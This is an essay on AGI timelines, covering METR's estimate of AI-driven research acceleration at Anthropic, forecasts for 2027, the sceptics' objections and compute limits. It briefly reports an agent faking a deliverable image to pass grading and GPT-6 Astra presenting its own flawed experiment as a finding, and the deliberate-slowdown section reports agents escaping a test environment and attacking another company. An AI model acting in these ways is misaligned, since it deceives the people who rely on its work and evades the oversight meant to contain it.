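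The estimate also depends on unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7x. According to Infobae, METR says its own figure is higher because it includes the newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks these models also matter because, with released models alone, a sceptic could say that Mythos was a single large step and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

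METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. According to Rodriguez, METR reasons that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits AI as the cause, since the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. One researcher told METR that Anthropic had found promising directions only because people could try ten ideas on Claude at once and see which worked.

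Staff put their own gains much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because an individual's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. If progress depended equally on researchers and compute, as in the illustration above, a 12x gain for every researcher would have sped it up by about 3.5x, which is above the top of METR's range.

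### How far outsiders can check the result

METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He promised a report with the company's own analysis in the coming weeks.

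That leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it needs the company's cooperation to get access. But METR did publish conclusions that were awkward for the company. In August Anthropic had said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. It also said that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible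 that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. Its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Ajeya Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's work on research must plausibly be the cause. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it might be about to meet this threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had met the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. The admission is informative because crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to costly security measures. But it isn't independent confirmation, since Anthropic is judging much the same internal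 data that METR saw.

METR also lists ways its estimate could be wrong even if the data are sound. AECI covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on other work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. But the index has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects. For instance, the growth of models' mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

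### Other explanations for the acceleration

The larger training run behind Mythos may have brought a one-off jump in ability, which would bring future progress forward without making later progress faster. According to Rodriguez, Toby Ord allows for such a jump and finds that Anthropic's scores have since risen only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, similarly found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data well. Benjamin Todd had already made the general argument before METR's assessment, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*: Mythos costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it is about five times larger, and a company can't keep enlarging its models at that rate.

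The estimate was also lower, at a 1.4x acceleration, when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its rivals, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than they do. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

The most serious alternative explanation, which would account for the whole change in slope, is that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), written after METR's assessment appeared, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models went through a very similar change in 2024. After OpenAI introduced reasoning models, its ECI scores rose about twice as fast as before and continued in a roughly straight line. Anthropic's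 models showed no such change until late 2025. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to explain the change at OpenAI. Epoch AI has found that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models, which is about the size of effect needed to explain the change in slope.

METR's finding about compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can change how it uses its compute without increasing the total any faster. METR saw figures for the compute used for each kind of training and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't tell how it weighed this alternative.

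The two explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If Anthropic was late to reinforcement learning, its scores should keep rising in a roughly straight line at the new rate until the gains from the method run out. If AI is driving the acceleration and its share of the research keeps growing, the line should steepen. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, but a few months of scores from a handful of models are too little evidence to decide between the two explanations.

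Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the test scores, which are just the part of the evidence that Anthropic let it publish. METR says that the redacted evidence made it take the 2x figure more seriously. The public evidence alone supports an acceleration between 1.4x and 2x, and does not establish the cause. Anyone who attributes most of a 2x acceleration to AI is trusting METR's reading of data they can't see.

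### From METR's estimate to a date in 2027

Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to forecast when AI will reach their Superhuman AI Researcher threshold, at which it could replace a company's human researchers. They first concluded that AI alone had sped up progress by 1.7x, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is about 1.7). The same calculation gives 1.2x at the low end of METR's range and 2.4x at the high end. With Ord's figure of 1.4x, it gives 1.3x, which is no more than the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026 before METR's assessment.

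The group then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways, all of which assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives | Assumption that drives the date |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Progress keeps its recent pace, with no further speed-up from automation |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI raises their output | Mid-2028 | The reports are accurate and the gains grow exponentially |
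| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 | The shares keep moving at the recent rate, with no speed-up from automation |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | December or July 2027 | December if staff reports are accurate, July if all meaningful automation came in the past 12 months |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Improvements in software alone can sustain the loop |
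| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 (median) | The 1.7x figure is right, and the matching runs describe the real world |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. Better choices let a company learn more from limited compute. The first method gives July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty about the model's parameters.

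The February date is earlier for two reasons. First, in the AI Futures Model, automation speeds up further progress. Second, in the typical run that matches a 1.7x speed-up, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required AI's speed-up to be only 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted dates became later.

This is also the least reliable date. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of the same model, the probability of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November 2026 was below 4%. If METR is right, the model was badly wrong about the present, and the new forecast rests on the small minority of runs that matched METR's estimate, which may have done so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and reached no strong conclusion.

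The simpler methods don't have that problem, but they are less independent of one another than they look. They draw mostly on data from one company, and two use staff reports of the kind that METR discounts. Davidson's model assumes that software improvements can sustain the loop, which is the point in dispute. The mid-2028 date would be later if staff exaggerate their gains, and the straight-line dates would be earlier if automation starts to speed up research more than it has so far.

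AGI could take longer still. Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster, so even they see a substantial chance of a delay after a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives.

Cotra makes the simpler argument that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within about a year. Rodriguez gives a similar example, in which two years of progress first take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. However long this series continues, it adds up to less than two years, which is why compounding produces such early dates. But METR has measured only the first term, and that speedup may be due partly to a larger training run or to late adoption of reinforcement learning. Cotra was giving her own opinion, not METR's, and had not seen the unredacted assessment.

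### How much research AI can do alone

Most of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from people working with AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to work without them, and there is less evidence that AI is close to that. Rodriguez says that Claude did almost none of the company's research from start to finish in early 2026 and about a quarter by August, with humans still supervising. These figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to make the ratings. Staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main source of the speed-up, though METR saw signs that they would soon matter more.

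Naam's objection rests on the gap between benchmarks and real work described in section 2. He finds this gap in internal data from both Google and OpenAI, and says it is growing every month. AI's horizon on real work also falls far short of what the *AI 2027* scenario, an earlier forecast from the AI Futures Project, predicted. He uses little data from Anthropic because it has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

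Naam and METR could both be right, because they study different companies and measure different things. An AI that fails at most long research tasks when it works alone can still make a team much faster if people give it short tasks and catch its mistakes. But Naam's data are evidence against extrapolating the acceleration to a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If people have to direct and check most of the work, their time limits the pace of research, and better models add less and less speed until they need less supervision.

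OpenAI's target is also somewhat later than most of the dates in the table. The company aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can make progress on deep learning and alignment. A system could do this without being better than the best human researchers.

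## The case against AGI within a few years

Both arguments for early AGI draw most of their evidence from coding, mathematics and AI research, where a computer can often check whether an answer is right. Many sceptics accept that AI will soon be superhuman at such work. They doubt that this will make it good at everything else, or they expect something outside the technology to slow it down. Several of their objections, even if correct, might delay AGI by only a few years.

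### Work that nobody can check quickly

80,000 Hours takes early AGI seriously, but sets out what it considers the best argument on the other side:

1. Reinforcement learning works best where someone can check the model's answers quickly.
2. Long, ill-defined tasks that depend on a lot of context have no such answers, and the training data contain few records of people doing them. AI will therefore stay poor at them.
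3. Most knowledge jobs consist largely of these tasks.
4. So AI will remain a tool, and people will remain the bottleneck in the economy and in science.

The third premise matters because the part of a job that AI doesn't speed up limits the total gain. Suppose a software engineer spends half her time writing code and the other half deciding what to build, coordinating with colleagues and making sense of a large code base. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, work that used to take 100 hours takes 50 + 5 = 55, so her output rises by a factor of 100/55, or about 1.8. If the coding took no time, her output would still only double. In general, speeding up a share s of a job by a factor k multiplies output by 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

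| Share of the job that AI makes ten times faster | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 80% | 3.6 |
| 95% | 6.9 |
| 100% | 10 |

The formula assumes that each project needs as much planning as before. An engineer who can build five prototypes in an afternoon may be able to skip the meeting about which one to build, and then she gains more than the formula predicts. Even so, AI has to take over nearly all of a job before output rises close to tenfold.

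If AI stopped improving at this point, its revenue would stop growing too. Free models would catch up with the best paid ones and cut into profits, leaving companies with less money for the next round of research.

The dispute is mostly about the first two premises. AI grading might overcome the obstacles they describe, because recognising a good strategy is easier than inventing one. The Remote Labor Index, a test built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, offers evidence on how well AI grading works and how much real work AI can do.

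Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Freelancers supplied the client's brief, the input files and the finished work for each project. The median project took them 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. When the index launched, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects, or 6 of the 240. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

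Part of the increase came from a better setup. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150 and a second agent that criticised its work until it was good enough or the money ran out. Still, three models tested in 2026 all beat every earlier one, and Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8. If the odds of success grew by the same factor over the next eight months as they had since the launch, the score would reach about 58% in spring 2027. That projection rests on only two data points and deserves little weight, but the growth so far is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI improves only where a program can check the answer.

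The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while people passed it on 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are weak at operating 3D software. Training models on AI-graded work would therefore reward the fakes that the judge missed.

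On the index, AI did no worse on projects that took people longer. The models still can't transcribe music, which a professional does quickly, yet they finish some projects in minutes that would take a person hours. So length alone doesn't make these projects hard for AI, though sceptics sometimes suggest it does, and a forecaster can't use METR's time horizons to predict when AI will be able to do this kind of work.

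Epoch AI tested models more directly by giving them its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for an employee. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it didn't let the models it was testing write enough text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An employee would have had to revise or reject every piece of work in the test. But Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time.

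In November Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the new models had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means writing it out so that a computer can verify each step. Hong (2026) then tested Fable 5.2 and five other models on Epoch's tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee. The sceptics' first two premises predict this contrast. Reliability is also a problem on well-defined questions. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a test of financial and data analysis correctly in all five attempts, which means it got more than a third of them wrong at least once.

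Other evidence shows AI improving at work that is hard to check. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. In March 2026 The New York Times found that most people preferred AI's writing to that of famous novelists. The hedge fund manager Ken Griffin said in January that AI's work was garbage after the first few sentences, but in May he said agents were doing in hours or days what had taken people with PhDs in finance weeks or months.

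Even very high scores on such tests would not fully answer the sceptics. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or that people can judge only after a long time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that the tasks in the index and two similar benchmarks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could automate a whole profession. The evidence from 2026 supports the premise that AI is much worse at messy work, but counts against the stronger premise that it will stay that way.

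### Learning on the job

A new employee may be of little use in her first month but very valuable after a year, because by then she knows how the company works and which mistakes matter. Language models don't learn on the job in this way, because their parameters are fixed after training. The only new information a model can use is what is in its context window (the text it can take in at once), including any notes it has saved.

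The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's main argument against very early AGI is that AI won't replace most workers, however clever it is, until it is capable of continual learning, which means improving through experience while people are using it. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of this view, AI must also learn from far fewer examples than it does now, and both advances probably require a breakthrough. Patel, quoted in *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), also notes that AI companies are building economically valuable skills into their models, which suggests to him that the companies don't expect the models to pick up those skills by themselves.

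AI might not need to learn as people do. With enough pretraining and a long enough context window, a model could perhaps read a company's whole archive at the start of each task instead of needing a year's experience. A company could also regularly retrain a model on records of its work. But results so far are mixed. In the test by Hong and colleagues, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's house style and still produced a cluttered graphic, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart. If models can't learn a style from examples, a longer context window won't help much.

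Sceptics have also underestimated what agents could do without continual learning. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy dismissed agents as slop and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he tried newer coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The agents had become useful to him without learning on the job. Programming may be a special case, though, because much of the context an agent needs is already in the code.

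Patel himself does not expect the obstacle to last for decades. In 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

### Practice that requires deployment

Tom Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that most jobs offer it nothing to practise on. The internet has plenty of writing about running a company, but hardly any step-by-step record of someone doing it. Code is the exception, because the text is the work itself. For most other jobs, he thinks, training a language model is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Models can write persuasive advice about the card game *Dominion*, for example, without playing it well.

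People usually reply that AI could learn more from less data, or that it could practise in simulations. Reed answers that a model can't learn more efficiently from data that don't exist. As for simulations, researchers inside a data centre would have no way to tell whether success in the simulation carried over to the real task. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. And for anything that depends on what customers or voters want, the information doesn't exist until those people make their choices. He expects an AI that improves itself in isolation to get better and better at its tests and then do badly outside. (The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.)

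If Reed is right, automating AI research will not quickly turn a Superhuman AI Researcher into AGI, an AI that is good at everything. He accepts that superintelligence is possible, but expects companies to reach it by spending years selling AI to businesses, finding out what goes wrong and collecting the missing data. He says his claim that this data is missing is partly a guess.

However, companies are already deploying AI widely, and AI could learn from each failed task if the customer agrees to share the data. Reed himself suggests that AI companies might take over whole industries one at a time to get the practice they need. He also says that an engineer at the company Mechanize spends about a week building a training environment for each failure observed in a frontier model. He takes this as a sign of how slow the process is, but 2,000 engineers working at that speed could deal with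 about 100,000 failures a year, and AI could do more and more of the work. Whether that is enough depends on how well the lessons carry over to other tasks, and Reed has seen no compelling evidence that they do.

AGI also requires less than the superintelligence Reed has in mind. 80,000 Hours points out that people learn messy jobs with only a few decades of practice, so that much experience is enough in principle. Mertens and colleagues found improvement across thousands of work tasks, which counts somewhat against Reed. But they chose text-based tasks suited to language models, where he would expect AI to do well.

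Epoch AI published Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines in 2025. He thinks that AI still lacks several major abilities, and that companies gained the earlier ones through enormous increases in computing power, which they can't keep repeating for much longer. He also expects progress to depend more on the growth of the whole economy, including its data and hardware, than on clever research. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, describes a related doubt about what geniuses in a data centre could discover. Several people have often made the same discovery at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus, which suggests that discoveries depend on the state of a culture and its tools as well as on individual brilliance.

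The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on adoption. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products and spreading those products through society. They expect the later stages to take decades, as they did with electricity, because organisations have to change how they work and because safety rules limit the use of AI where mistakes could do serious harm. This argument is strong for transformative AI, which Ord defines by its effects, but weaker for AGI, because a system could pass a test of ability years before most companies had learned to use it. Slow adoption would delay AGI only if, as Reed believes, AI needs wide use to become capable.

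### Whether language models are the wrong approach

Some researchers think that no amount of extra training will turn a language model into AGI. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that people understand the world through perception and action, and that a system trained on text can't acquire this understanding. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text explains it. Within months GPT-3.5 could answer questions about this example with some consistency, and GPT-4 did so easily.

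LeCun has since changed his timeline more than his view of language models. In 2025 he said AGI was probably several years away and perhaps not decades. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The two statements are compatible because he expects a different kind of system to reach that level.

Marcus's position has shifted in a similar way. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall, and he has long argued that AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, as in ordinary computer programs. When language models later improved by writing and running code, he said this vindicated the hybrid approach. He may be right, but if AI companies are already adding what he thought was missing, his argument is no longer much of a reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

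Specific predictions that language models would never manage some task have often been wrong, so forecasters should give new ones little weight. The more general claim, that AGI needs at least one new idea, is harder to dismiss. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, also makes this claim, according to 80,000 Hours (2025).

80,000 Hours estimates that advances as fundamental as deep learning or the transformer (the network design behind current language models) come along about every ten years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next four years is 1 − e^(−4/10), or 33%, and the median wait is about seven years. Developers then need time to make the advance work at scale, and getting from the transformer to GPT-4 took almost six years. On these rough assumptions, a forecaster who is sure that AGI requires one such advance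 should expect AGI around 2040. More researchers, more computing power and help from AI could all bring that date forward. If AGI needs only a smaller advance, such as reasoning models, the delay could be very short, because advances of that size have come every year or two.

### What interest rates imply

80,000 Hours also asks why, if AGI is close, the rest of the world isn't acting like it. Markets are the most interesting case because investors lose money when they are wrong. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI soon.

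People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill them have no reason to save for later. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract lenders. Economists write this as r = ρ + γg, where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience (including the risk that they won't be alive), g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and ordinary growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 20%, the rate would be 21%.

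A ten-year bond reflects what investors expect over the whole decade. Suppose, purely for illustration, that transformative AI either arrives after four years and raises growth to 20%, or does not arrive within the decade. The bond's price is then an average of its prices in the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, which gives these yields:

| Investors' probability of transformative AI in four years | Real yield on a ten-year bond |
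|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.7% |
| 25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 7.0% |
| 100% | 13.8% |

In mid-2025 inflation-protected ten-year US government bonds yielded about 2%, far from the yields in the lower rows of the table. Investors as a group were clearly not expecting explosive growth within a few years. But we can't infer from this whether they gave it no chance or a 10% chance, because the yields in those two cases differ by only 0.7 percentage points, and government borrowing or central bank policy can easily move rates by that much. These yields also predate the evidence of 2026, so anyone using the argument today needs current ones. A rise would be ambiguous too, because AI companies' heavy borrowing and investment could push rates up even if most investors expected only modest growth.

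Markets may also be wrong. US share prices, for example, reached a record high on 19 February 2020, weeks before the COVID lockdowns, when the spread of the virus was already public knowledge. Few investors have studied AI closely, and those who have can't easily profit from their view through bonds. If you bet on higher rates, you make money only once other investors agree with you, and if that happens just before AGI arrives, you have little time to spend it.

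The theory could also fail if most of the gains from AI went to a few owners, because other people might save more for fear of losing their jobs, which would hold rates down. If AGI took a decade to spread through the economy, it would not raise growth to 20% in year five. Low interest rates are therefore better evidence against imminent explosive growth than against AGI. They should make a forecaster more doubtful of a confident prediction of transformative AI by 2030, but they hardly affect the claim that AGI has at least a 10% chance of arriving by then.

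### Deliberate slowdown

Governments or companies could also delay AGI on purpose. 80,000 Hours names messy work and regulation as the two big reasons to expect slower progress. Events in 2026 made a deliberate delay more plausible. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. After further incidents, the Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training of its latest models. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

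The pauses show that a leading company will stop work when something goes badly wrong, but not that it will stop for long. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. A pause may also delay AGI by less than its own length, because data centre construction continues and researchers can develop ideas to test later. To delay AGI by many years, governments would probably have to restrict computing power or large training runs in all the leading countries, and keep the restrictions in place while each country worried that others were cheating.

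Many forecasters, including 80,000 Hours and Lifland and colleagues, have good reasons to leave out the possibility that governments will slow AI down, as they do. Benchmarks and chip sales are little help in predicting what politicians will do. A government deciding whether to slow AI down also needs to know what would happen if it didn't, so a forecast that already included the government's response would be less useful to it. But someone planning a career needs to include the chance of a slowdown, because what actually happens will affect them.

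### Delays of years and delays of decades

80,000 Hours thinks most of the technical obstacles can be overcome eventually but could push AGI into the late 2030s. Whether an obstacle delays AGI by years or decades often depends more on how fast AI is improving at the relevant work than on how bad it is today. Suppose AI's performance on messy work has to double ten times before it can do most jobs. That would take a little over three years if performance doubles every four months, but twenty years if it doubles every two years.

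| Objection | Delay of years if | Delay of decades if |
|---|---|---|
| Work that is hard to check | AI starts from a lower level there but improves almost as fast as in coding | Improvement is several times slower, or stalls |
| No learning on the job | Longer context, regular retraining or one new method is enough | AI needs several breakthroughs |
| Practice requires deployment | Companies adopt AI quickly and share their data, and lessons carry over between tasks | Each occupation needs its own slow round of deployment |
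| Wrong approach | Developers can add what is missing to current systems | They have to start again with a different kind of system |
| Deliberate slowdown | Companies pause after incidents, or one country regulates | The leading countries agree on limits and keep to them |

Interest rates are not in the table because they say nothing about what the obstacle is.

The delays can't simply be added together, because one discovery could remove much of the first three obstacles. A method that let AI learn efficiently from experience would help with messy work and reduce the amount of deployment it needs. If no such method were found, all three obstacles would persist. For messy work, the evidence from 2026 fits the middle column better, since scores are low but rising fast. That evidence is much less informative about learning on the job and practice through deployment, because most tests give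 a model a self-contained task and stop when it submits the result.

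## Why the yearly chance of AGI may fall after about 2030

AI improves because companies keep adding computing power and researchers, but they can't keep adding them at the current rate much beyond 2030. Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article on AGI by 2030, expects that between about 2028 and 2032, either AI will become good enough to sustain its own progress or progress will slow. If it slows, the chance that AGI arrives in any given year will fall too. Todd therefore doubts that AGI is as likely to arrive in the five years after the next five as in the next five, as someone with no idea when it will arrive might assume.

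Effective compute combines training compute with better algorithms, and nobody knows how much of it AGI needs. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI could need anything up to a million times today's level, and gives each of the six tenfold steps the same probability. At the recent growth rate of 12x a year, developers get through slightly more than one step a year. If growth slows to 2.5x a year, each step takes two and a half years, so much less of the probability falls in each year.

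### Growth in computing power so far

Todd says the total computing power available for AI is growing 3x a year. Epoch AI's current estimate is a little lower, with the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter growing about 2.5x a year since 2024, after roughly 6x in 2023. The data show signs of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull between two generations of chips.

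The leading AI companies' compute has been growing faster than the world's total AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. This was possible because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their combined compute grew 4x a year while the total grew 2.5x, a 25% share would reach 100% in about three years, in 2028. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

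### Chips

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all the leading AI chips. Until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for phone chips, so AI chip production could grow quickly by taking over that capacity. Todd says AI chips now use around half of the most advanced capacity. After one more doubling, AI chip production could grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories.

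Todd's figure of half is about right for the 3-nanometre process that new AI chips use, but too high for advanced chips as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made, here for the 3 to 5 nanometre generations). *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) puts AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre output at just under 60% in 2026 and forecasts 86% for 2027. Its figures are higher largely because all the main families of AI chips are moving to 3 nanometres in 2026, and because they include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers.

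AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. The same four designers already used over 90% of both in 2025. Growth continued because TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Fabs are harder to expand. Chiam and colleagues think TSMC can't fully meet demand for 3-nanometre chips for the next two years, because it must build more cleanroom space before installing equipment.

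Further ahead, the limit may be lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates how many AI chips those machines could produce:

1. The chips for one gigawatt of data centre capacity need about 2 million EUV passes, each of which exposes one wafer once.
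2. A machine makes about 75 passes an hour and runs 90% of the time, or roughly 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt therefore takes about 3.5 machines working for a year.
3. The industry has 250 to 300 machines. ASML can make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and even with very aggressive expansion only a little over 100 a year by 2030. That brings the total to about 700.
4. If all 700 worked only on AI chips, they could produce enough for 200 gigawatts a year.

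This ceiling is still far off. In July 2026 all the world's AI computing drew tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But once AI uses most of the machines, its growth depends on new ones, and adding 100 machines to 600 raises capacity by only 17% a year. Todd uses a similar figure, 20% a year from 2029. With chips themselves improving by 30% a year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year. (Patel leaves out improvements in the speed of the machines, so the real limit is somewhat higher.)

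How much this would slow AI depends on how fast algorithms improve. At 12x a year, effective compute grows 144-fold in two years. If training compute grew only 1.56x a year (1.2 × 1.3) but algorithms still became three times as efficient each year, the same increase would take 3.2 years. Todd estimates three to five years, or five to seven if the research workforce also grows much more slowly.

### Electricity and money

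Todd expects AI chips to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold expansion would take 40% or more. Other forecasts for 2028 range from 3.5% to 8.4%. The country could build enough power plants for such an expansion, but regulation or a shortage of skilled workers might delay them. Electricity is probably an easier problem than chips, because it is a small part of the cost of running AI and companies could afford two or three times the current price.

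Companies are already spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres that could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in 2028. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions. The largest AI data centre Epoch AI knows of cost about $35 billion, so a hundred of them would cost $3.5 trillion, although with better chips a company would need fewer. That would be more than the Apollo programme cost and comparable to investment in railways during the industrial revolution.

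Anthropic's spending shows how soon money could become a limit. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. If that grew 4x a year for three more years, it would reach $2.6 trillion a year, which only enormous AI revenue could pay for. The big cloud companies are also running out of spare cash. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

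Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a data centre takes one to two years and a new cutting-edge fab takes four to five. Investors want to see returns from one step before they pay for the next, so longer waits slow the expansion. On this estimate, the first trillion-dollar cluster would be delayed from about 2030 to about 2035. OpenAI's spending hasn't shown this slowdown so far. It was growing 2.2x a year when Epoch made the estimate, and Epoch now puts the growth at 3x a year.

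### Researchers

As ideas get harder to find, maintaining a constant rate of progress takes a growing research workforce. According to Todd, OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. Headcount is only a rough guide to the size of the research workforce, because many employees don't do research. But if OpenAI kept growing tenfold every four years, it would have 300,000 employees by 2033, and no company could find that many skilled AI researchers. Todd expects the workforce to keep growing easily until the end of the decade and more slowly in the early 2030s.

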